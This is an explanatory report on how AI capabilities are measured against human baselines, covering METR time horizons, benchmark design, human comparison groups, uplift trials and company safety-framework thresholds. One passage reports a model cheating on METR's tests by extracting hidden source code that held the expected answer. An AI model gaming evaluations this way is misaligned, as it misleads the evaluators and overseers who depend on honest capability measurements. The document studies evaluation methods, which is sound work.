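The numbers in brackets are a 95 per cent confidence interval. The upper end is so high because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find where its success rate drops to half, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the set contains few very long tasks and that the human times for these are more often guesses. Her colleague David Rein wrote, as Lee reports, that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR considers any value above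 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. Her revised view is reasonable even though the interval is so wide, because its lower end is already above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

Cheating makes the latest models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it never did, while counting them as failures may exclude tasks it could have done honestly.

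Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart of horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In September, METR (2026) used just five tasks to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The tasks included a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's tests of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

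Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much real work involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. Naam makes the same objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside AI companies. He writes that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could do with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of somebody's job, though it doesn't make METR's values wrong for METR's tasks.

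### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. Under this method, a task is hard for AI if only the most able systems solve it. Nguyen and Fithian then related human time to AI difficulty with a curve whose slope could change where that fit the data better.

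Over most of the range, the relation was close to METR's straight line, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes an engineer 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. The new curve predicted success better than the straight line did on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out when fitting it.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent very different amounts of progress. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes improves tenfold on METR's chart, as does one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but the first improvement is much easier. A model with a 15-minute horizon may be only slightly more able than GPT-4, whose horizon is 4 minutes.

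The correction matters most for older systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and little for the newest. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to rank the systems well, but the conversion into hours is doubtful. Nobody knows what the relation between difficulty and time looks like beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks. It could be flat again, in which case a model's horizon might grow from two days to two weeks with only a small improvement in ability, or it could be steep.

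### Does a long task get riskier as it goes on?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model might have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive material. A model with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes would succeed on half of tasks that take a human that long, and on a quarter of tasks that take twice as long.

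The values for Opus 4.5 do not fit a constant risk of failure, which would put its 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes. METR found 27. The model fails more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply, and less often on long ones. Ord and others later found similar patterns in many models and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the risk within each task never changes. For example, half the tasks could have a half-life of ten hours and the rest a half-life of one hour.

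| Human time | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% |

Judging by the average, the risk is 28 per cent in the first hour but about 8 per cent an hour between the fourth and the eighth. It seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks the model completes are of the easier kind. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's could come from risks that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided the curve declines gently enough that the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80 per cent horizon is less than a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon.

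Running each task twice can help show whether a model's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, the model should succeed on both runs of a one-hour task as often as on a single run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because either way it has two hours of work in which to fail. If both runs succeed more often than that, the risk may be rising. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model gave clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results pointed to a risk that doesn't fall. In the newer data, the results depended on the source of the human times, and the evidence against a falling risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed.

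These results rest on assumptions that Zhao says can't be tested with the data. One is that longer tasks differ from shorter ones only in length. Two runs might also agree because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give models the same task in several lengths. Until they do, we can't tell from METR's curves whether a model that can do a day's work would fail in the second week of a longer task.

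### Where human time predicts less

The time a task takes a person predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but less well elsewhere. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests systems that operate a computer from screenshots. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, and the median task takes a skilled user about 1.6 hours. The best setup, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks, though later models may do better.

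Tasks that take people longer were also harder for the AI models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none of those that take over 163 minutes. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3 per cent were hard for AI, meaning an average score below 0.3 out of 1.

But short tasks were not reliably easy. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11.1 per cent were easy for the machines and 44.4 per cent were hard. These percentages imply that the group had only nine tasks, so just one was easy. In one task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time the AI has looked at a screenshot and decided where to click, the button has moved. This example is better evidence than the percentages because it explains why a machine can fail at a task that takes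 a person seconds.

The results are different in mathematics. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems from a website whose problems combine mathematics with programming. As on METR's tasks, the models succeeded less often on problems that took people longer. But they also measured how much text the models wrote for each correct answer, as a substitute for working time.

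They wanted to test a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that a machine's search grows much faster than a human's as proofs get longer. This is a precise version of "only faster". If people are better at ignoring bad ideas, a fast machine should win on easy problems and lose its lead on hard ones. Holmes and Schmitt fitted the formula

machine effort = *a* × (human time)<sup>*b*</sup>,

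where *b* above 1 would support Gowers. For 20 of 25 model setups, *b* was below 1. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long cost the model only about 4.4 times as much text.

On these problems, the machines' advantage in effort grew as the problems got harder. But the calculation includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it leaves out those on which the model's search failed altogether. Holmes and Schmitt also suspect that people spend much of their time writing and correcting code, which models do quickly. If so, a model could be slower than a person at the mathematics and still have the advantage overall.

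The human times are uncertain as well. The website's clock starts when it publishes a problem, not when somebody begins work, so a person who sleeps for eight hours and then solves a problem in one may appear to have needed nine. Holmes and Schmitt therefore used the five fastest solvers. The same GPT-5.4 answers gave a 50 per cent horizon of 2.7 hours when measured against the single fastest solver and 107 hours when measured against the fastest 50.

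### Hours of thinking and hours of repetition

Tasks that take a person a month can be very different from each other. The commenter who had worked on lidar compared that research with summarising a 10,000-page book. Each might take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought language models would never do the research without new algorithms. Ngo replied that an expert with a month would write an unusually good summary, full of connections that a quick reader misses, and that a machine would take much longer to match it than to write a passable one. So the time a person needs for a task means little unless we also know how good the result has to be.

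Volume alone can lengthen a task. A clerk who takes five minutes to check an invoice needs an hour for a dozen and a full working day for 96. An accurate program could check either batch, so its time horizon would depend on how large a batch the testers assembled. *OSWORLD 2.0* excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat a step or combine unrelated jobs.

One test for volume is whether more people would finish the job sooner. Five hundred clerks can share a million invoices with almost no loss, but 500 engineers could not design the lidar in an hour. Another test is whether the same person would be faster if they started the job again from nothing. The clerk would need as long as before, but the engineer, who now knows what works, might need only a few days. Most of the engineer's month went into finding out what to do, and only those hours are evidence of difficulty.

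Volume can still make a task hard if one mistake spoils the whole task. Suppose a program checks each invoice correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and passes only if it makes no mistakes. It has an even chance of checking 693 invoices without a mistake, which is about 58 hours of human work. If engineers reduce its error rate to one in 10,000, its horizon rises to about 578 hours, although it hasn't learned to do anything new. It is more capable because a company can now trust it with a larger job, but it is no better at problems that need a new idea.

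Something similar may explain part of METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Zhao's proposal to vary the length of a single task could help separate these causes. Researchers could give a model 10, 100 and 1,000 similar files to correct, and then a single program with 10, 100 and 1,000 parts that all affect one another. A model that improved only on the files would have become more reliable, while one that also improved on the program would have become better at keeping track of how many parts interact.

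## Which humans, with which tools, make a fair baseline?

A five-hour task on METR's scale takes the engineers METR recruited five hours. Beginners would have needed longer, which would have given the same AI model a longer time horizon. Anyone who sets a human baseline has to decide whom to recruit, how to train and pay them, how much time and how many attempts to give them, which tools to allow, and how to score and combine the results. Any of these decisions can change whether the person or the machine does better.

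### Whom to test, and on what terms

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, and gave 20 of them to six people, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. One participant who disliked mathematics solved 8, two who liked it solved 14 and 15, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

A year later, Google's Minerva model solved 34 per cent of the MATH problems when it gave one answer to each, and 50 per cent when it gave the most common of many answers. The participant who disliked mathematics had solved 40 per cent, so Minerva beat that person only when it gave the most common of many answers. It lost to the other five either way. Even this comparison is uncertain, because someone who gets 8 out of 20 right might get anything from about 20 to 60 per cent on a much longer test. Language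 models have since scored higher than all six people.

The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic slips that a calculator would probably have prevented. A model that scored 95 per cent would outscore the medallist only if the medallist had no calculator.

Practice matters when people and models score close together. Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tests. Their crowd workers learned each test from a short description and 20 examples, whereas models could train on hundreds of thousands of examples for some of the tests. People scored 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate, and within months a model scored 88.4. With another hour of practice, people might have outscored the model, but nobody tested this at the time.

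People also do better when they have a reason to try. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) re-examines a well-known comparison of ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians who answered 195 medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78 per cent of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22 per cent of the physicians'. Collins downloaded the answers and found that the physicians' averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One physician gave little more than a "no" to a person worried about arm pain when sneezing.

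These physicians were volunteers on a public forum, and the gap might have narrowed or disappeared if someone had paid them to spend twenty minutes on each question. But for a patient choosing between the forum and the chatbot, the short answers are the right comparison. Collins adds that people discussing whether AI should replace doctors tend to imagine an excellent doctor with plenty of time, who may not be the one available.

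A time limit can also reverse a result, as it did in RE-Bench, where AI agents led after two hours and experts after eight. The scoring method can reverse a result too. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's group asked people and models to solve simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 and state the rule behind each answer. When the answer was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and models about 70 per cent.

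Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 such puzzles and people solve 70. If a point also requires the intended rule, the model gets 56 and people get 63. Which scoring method is better depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know whether the solver will cope with new puzzles should care about the rule. But a strict examiner may also mark down a rule that fits every example and merely differs from the designer's.

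### Changing the rules of an olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by fully solving five of the six problems. School students take this contest alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, responded by imagining ways a team leader could help the students without solving any problem for them.

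The team leader could allow several days for each problem, or rewrite the questions in a form the students find easier. The students could have calculators, algebra software, textbooks and the internet. All six could work on the same problem and tell each other about dead ends, while the leader steered them away from unpromising ideas. The leader could submit only the best of their six solutions. If none was good enough, the team could withdraw without disclosing that it had taken part.

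The students would still have written every solution, but Tao thought that some of these changes might take a team from missing bronze to winning gold. Extra attempts help a team as they help a model under pass@k. If six students each have an independent 15 per cent chance of solving a hard problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62 per cent. A leader who can recognise a correct proof can therefore roughly quadruple the success rate by choosing which solution to hand in.

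Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with each other or with the contestants without a controlled test whose format the competitors did not choose. The organisers need to fix the format before anyone sees the results, because afterwards they know which format favours which side, and a company can choose not to report the formats in which its system failed.

Even when the format is fixed, people can disagree about what counts as one contestant. Google said that its system kept to the four and a half hours but explored several possible solutions in parallel. That is like one student trying several ideas, but also like a team of students sharing theirs. The rules are formally the same as for the students, but how much the system can do in four and a half hours depends on how many processors Google gives it.

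### Half an hour and the open web

If a machine's only advantage is knowing more facts, a clever person with a search engine might be able to match it. *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) tested something close to this with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for doctorates wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled non-experts with similar training in a different field also tried, so a physicist might get a question about organic chemistry. The non-experts could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

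With half an hour and access to the web, the non-experts got 34 per cent of the questions right. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. The experts got 65 per cent, or 74 per cent if Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The non-experts' lead over guessing was therefore less than a quarter of the experts' lead.

This is good evidence that a short search does not replace expertise. It doesn't show that more time never could, since experts gain their expertise through years of study. The non-experts lacked the background to tell which search results mattered, and they couldn't acquire it in half an hour.

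The experts' score also depends on which experts are tested and on which questions. Most companies report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts tended to get right and most non-experts got wrong. The original experts scored about 81 per cent on these questions and the non-experts about 22, which is worse than guessing. Both scores are partly a result of how Rein and colleagues picked the questions. OpenAI later gave the same subset to new experts, who scored about 70 per cent. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also uses this figure.

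| People | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the web | Larger set | 34% |
| Experts | Larger set | 65% |
| Experts, recognised mistakes discounted | Larger set | 74% |
| Experts whose answers helped select the questions | Diamond | about 81% |
| New experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | about 70% |

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o1 had scored about 77 per cent on Diamond and had surpassed human experts. o1 scored higher than the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than the original experts. The choice of expert group no longer affects the result, because Google reported 91.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Both scores are above every human figure in the table, though the questions have been public since 2023 and some may have been in the training data.

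Each expert answered questions only in their own field, so the 70 or 81 per cent is the score of a panel of biologists, physicists and chemists. A single scientist who sat the whole test would do much worse. Because the model answered questions in all three fields, its lead over any one person is larger than the table shows.

### One team or all of them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, held a contest in 2025 to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. About 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on the same 23 problems, which OpenAI's o4-mini also attempted.

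| Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | about 19% |
| o4-mini | about 22% |
| Solved by at least one team | about 35% |

The model solved five problems, more than the average team, but the eight teams combined solved eight. Epoch noted that the contest had a harder mix of problems than FrontierMath as a whole. After adjusting for this, it estimated that an average team would score about 30 per cent on the full benchmark and all the teams combined about 50 per cent.

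Models have improved greatly since the contest, so its result is weak evidence about who would win now. The range in the human score still shows why the counting method matters. Counting a problem as solved if any of eight teams solves it is much like pass@8 for a model, so a fair comparison would give the model eight attempts too. Even then, the model may repeat the same mistake across its attempts, while the teams may bring different expertise, such as a number theorist on one and a topologist on another.

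The average suits someone who can hire one team or run one model, but finding out whether the model has gone beyond what people can do requires the pooled figure and more time for the teams. A team that worked together on all 23 problems had less than 12 minutes for each. Mathematicians often spend months on a problem of their own, so a failure after 12 minutes doesn't show the limit of their ability.

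### What published comparisons leave out

Because a human baseline involves so many choices, readers can judge one only if its makers explain what they did, and often they don't. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of general-purpose AI models. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for reliable comparisons, even though developers frequently call their models superhuman.

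Romero and colleagues describe faults in human baselines as pervasive. Researchers test few people, often whoever is easy to reach, such as their own students or collaborators. People and models sometimes answer different sets of questions. Many studies give a human average without a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether a three-point lead could be due to chance.

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives a benchmark no points if its designers don't report human performance, 10 if they report a human score and 15 if they also explain how they obtained it. This is a modest standard, because the designers could earn all 15 points by testing three graduate students for ten minutes, as long as they disclosed this.

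Good reporting matters most when a test informs a decision about safety. If a company says that its model outperforms experts on questions about dangerous viruses, a government needs to know whether those experts were virologists with a laboratory's reference books or biology students working from memory. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for such tests.

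Under their checklist, a company's report should describe the people tested and how it recruited them, give statistics on their performance, and explain how their test differed from the model's. It should also explain how the testers elicited the human performance, and a useful explanation has to state the time limit and the resources people could use. A company without a human baseline should say why it has none and offer another point of comparison. The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could meet it in full with a poor baseline, but outsiders could then see that it was poor.

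*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three companies' reports from spring 2025 and found noticeable departures from it. Example questions and details of how the testers had set up the model were among the weakest areas across the industry.

Academic papers may omit the human comparison altogether. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to classify 18,574 papers that test language models in applied fields. They argue that a paper can describe its model and settings perfectly and still leave readers unable to interpret the result. For example, if a model correctly answers 70 per cent of a set of legal questions, it matters whether a practising lawyer would correctly answer 60 or 95 per cent.

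The audit looked for three faults in papers on medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, where one would expect a human comparison. The first was using a model about a generation behind the best available. The second was testing the model in a basic way or leaving out important settings. The third was drawing a conclusion about "AI" in general without a human comparator. Of 8,921 papers, 8.9 per cent had all three faults. When either a missing comparator or a general conclusion counted as the third fault, the share rose to 36.8 per cent of a slightly smaller group. Both figures combine several faults, so neither is the share of papers without a human comparator. The audit also classified papers mainly from their abstracts, so it could have missed baselines described only in the body of a paper.

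The audit also suggests that a careful baseline can mislead when the model tested is outdated. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, by a gap somewhat larger than that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers may recruit excellent doctors, pay them properly and show that they beat the model tested, even though a better model was already available.

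### Scales built on whole populations

Two proposals from 2026 would replace the assortment of students, volunteers and experts with a standard human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. People and AI systems would do the same tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

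The tasks would cover ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, attention and social understanding. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The resulting profile might place a system at the 99th percentile for memory and the 20th for social understanding. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

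A system that scored above the sample's median in all ten faculties would meet a higher standard than matching an average person overall. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all ten. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but many people who are average overall would fall below the median in at least one faculty.

The proposal is much more useful for claims about general intelligence than for claims about a profession. The median adult can't remove an appendix or draft a merger agreement, so beating that adult at reasoning and memory is little evidence that a system can replace a surgeon or a lawyer. Burnell and colleagues agree that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the actual work. The scale is also weak at its upper end, because the top one per cent of a sample of 1,000 people is ten people, too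 few to learn much about the best mathematicians or chess players.

Romero and colleagues want a scale that continues beyond the top one per cent. They define the difficulty of a question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

level = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*).

If the base *B* is 10, each level makes success ten times rarer, so one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level 4 question. An AI system that can handle level 3 reasoning and level 4 factual knowledge is further ahead of people in knowledge than in reasoning, even though the two tests have nothing else in common. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each of 18 kinds of demand, so that a level means the same thing for all of them. After this adjustment, they found that current AI systems compare better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

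Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start from published results on school tests such as PISA and on several collections of reasoning questions. They give a language model the question, the test-takers' success rate and a description of who they were, and have it estimate the share of humanity that would succeed. The estimate has to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

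In a check of the method, the model predicted the results of a whole sample from those of one group within it. The best version made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. This is encouraging for populations that resemble the sample, but it is weaker evidence about adults who never went to school, since the tests include hardly any of them. The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses a language model's estimates of human ability to judge the ability of language models.

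Both proposals still require a choice of reference group. If 40 per cent of educated adults can answer a question but only 10 per cent of all living people can, the question is at level 0.4 for the first group and level 1 for the second on the base-10 logarithmic scale. A system that can only just answer such questions would seem ordinary compared with Burnell's sample but rather impressive compared with humanity as a whole.

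### When the human works with AI

All these baselines assume that testers can separate the person from the machine, which is getting harder. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models build AI programs for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder must question a simulated customer about what the business needs, then design, write and test the program. Two people attempted each of seven tasks, with a loose limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The paper compared their results with those of Opus 4.8 working alone.

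The scores run from 0 to 1, and the verdict depends heavily on how one combines the two human attempts.

| Human score used | Tasks where the machine led | Tasks where people led | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker attempt | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Better attempt | 1 | 6 | 0 |

On the task of turning recorded customer calls into structured notes, for example, the two people scored 0.45 and 0.74, and the machine averaged 0.64. With two attempts per task, luck may explain much of these differences. The machine's average is also inflated because it excludes builds that didn't produce a working program.

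There is a good case for letting participants use AI. Few programmers now work without an AI assistant, so a baseline that excludes one would not reflect their usual working conditions. A manager deciding whether to leave a project to an AI also needs to know what an employee could achieve with the same AI. And a ban is hard to enforce outside a supervised room. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of a group of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarising task meant for people.

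The argument against such a baseline is that it no longer measures people. Participants can hand in whatever the assistant produces, so a person with the machine should in principle do at least as well as the machine alone. No result could then show that the machine had exceeded human ability. By the same reasoning, people could match a superintelligence if they were allowed to build one first. The baseline would also rise with every new assistant. If people scored 0.6 this year and 0.8 next year, a reader couldn't tell whether the people or the software had improved, and a model that improved by the same amount would seem to have made no progress.

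The rule that both sides should have the same tools works for a calculator or a search engine, which either side can use. But if the tool is the system being tested, giving it to the person means comparing the system alone with a person using the system.

Comparing people who use an AI assistant with the AI alone is still useful, because it measures what the person adds. In AppSci-Bench, people drew out 83 per cent of the customer's requirements, while Opus 4.8 alone drew out 59 per cent and the best model 65 per cent. People may have done better partly because they asked better questions and partly because they worked in Claude Code, while the models ran in a simpler harness built for the benchmark. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 59 per cent in Claude Code and 45 per cent in that harness, on a stricter measure and with otherwise similar instructions. Having the assistant did not guarantee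 that people would match its performance, since both people who did the slide-making task did worse than the model alone.

A better design would test three groups on the same tasks: people without AI, people with it, and the AI alone in the same software. Comparing the first and last groups would show whether the AI can do what people can do by themselves, and comparing the last two would show whether adding a person still improves on the AI alone. Trials that measure what access to AI adds compare the first two. Srivastava and colleagues tested only the last two groups, which used different software. Their results don't show how an unaided engineer would have done in four hours, and engineers who are used to working without AI will become harder to recruit as more learn their trade with an assistant.

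## What does the machine add to what people could already do?

AI companies that assess dangerous models ask what people achieve with a model that they would not have achieved without it. They ask this because a model can be dangerous without matching an expert's knowledge, if it helps a beginner do something they couldn't have done alone. Even a model that outscores every expert may add nothing if the beginner could have found the same help in a library.

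Measuring what an AI system adds requires a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of what people would have achieved without the system in a stated time and with stated tools. *Uplift* is the difference between that baseline and what comparable people achieve with the system.

### Differences, ratios and chance

Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 10 per cent of people finish a task with a search engine and 15 per cent finish it when they also have an AI model, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

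| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 |

The difference shows how many more people will succeed with AI. If 1,000 people try each of these tasks, AI adds about one success on the first, 50 on the second and 300 on the third. The ratio shows how much an existing risk grows, but its maximum depends on the baseline. When 60 per cent succeed without help, AI can multiply the success rate by at most 1.67, so a company that promised to act only when a model doubled success would never have to act on that task.

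People who choose to use AI may be more able or more determined than people who don't, so anyone who simply compares the two groups could mistake the effect of those traits for the effect of the AI. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI. The groups will still differ before anyone uses it, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

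A trial measures what the AI adds to the tools used by the control group, the people without that AI. Those tools might be a search engine or last year's model, and in the second case the trial measures only the improvement since last year.

A trial also needs enough *statistical power*, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 100 people in each group, a trial would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 15 per cent. It would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance.

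### Where the companies set the baseline

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that define how capable a model must be before they add safeguards or stop development. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so this baseline is roughly a novice with the internet but no chatbot.

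OpenAI was still using this baseline in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, repeats the comparison with 2021 in the second of its three risk tiers. In August the company said it was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to classify GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

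The threshold allows the novice "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021 but doesn't specify for how many hours, so anyone who tests it has to choose a deadline.

OpenAI's rule for deciding which dangers to track comes closer to specifying the conditions. It requires, among other things, that the harm be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already cause it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. A model can therefore create a new danger by letting many people do cheaply what a few experts could already do.

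Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, compared models with search engines and textbooks. The test in later versions is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the test is whether a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so applying this test requires an estimate of how many people would try. Laboratory trials can't provide that estimate.

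### Frozen and moving baselines

A *frozen* baseline, such as OpenAI's, compares each new model with what people could use at a fixed date, while a *moving* baseline compares it with whatever people can already use. The choice matters most when models improve in small steps, as in this invented example.

| Best tool available | Novices who succeed | Ratio to previous tool | Ratio to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
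| Search engine, 2021 | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 21% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Model C | 28% | 1.3 | 2.8 |

If a company had promised to act when success doubled, it would act on model B under the frozen baseline. Under the moving baseline it would never act, even though success nearly tripled, because each model improved only a little on the one before. Freezing the baseline keeps a company from treating a danger as normal just because it grew gradually.

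The moving baseline is better for judging what one release changes. If model B is freely available, withholding model C prevents 7 successes in every 100 attempts, not the 18 measured against 2021 conditions, because people can still use model B.

OpenAI's capability threshold is fixed, but if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the other company. Without these conditions, every company could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to its least careful competitor, though OpenAI still judges for itself whether it has met them.

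The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both kinds of baseline in one table. A model belongs in the lowest tier for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", but the table doesn't specify a date for that baseline. Search engines now write answers with AI, so models can qualify for the lowest tier more easily as the public tools improve.

Smaller developers can also use a fixed set of older AI models as a baseline. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template on the website of the evaluator METR, lets a developer regard its model as safe from catastrophic misuse if three conditions hold. The model must be behind the best general models of early 2024, score well below both those models and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous abilities, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If the model only had to be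 behind the best current models, a developer could keep meeting that condition with increasingly dangerous models as long as another developer stayed ahead.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a more recent proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, to cap how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Companies could adjust the cap as safety techniques became more trusted and as human abilities developed. If those abilities include what people can do with AI, each new assistant would raise the cap for the next one. OpenAI also wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity doesn't compare a model with what people can do, so other tests would be needed to show how far ahead of them it was.

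A frozen baseline is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Websites have changed since 2021, many now contain text written by AI, and participants may have learned to study with a chatbot. The nearest practical substitute is today's internet with AI tools blocked.

### When the pace is the danger

All three companies also watch for models that speed up AI research. Here they treat speed itself as the capability of concern, even if human researchers would eventually have made the same discoveries.

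OpenAI rates a model "High" for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One sign of the "Critical" level is an AI agent that does research better than any human. The other is a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

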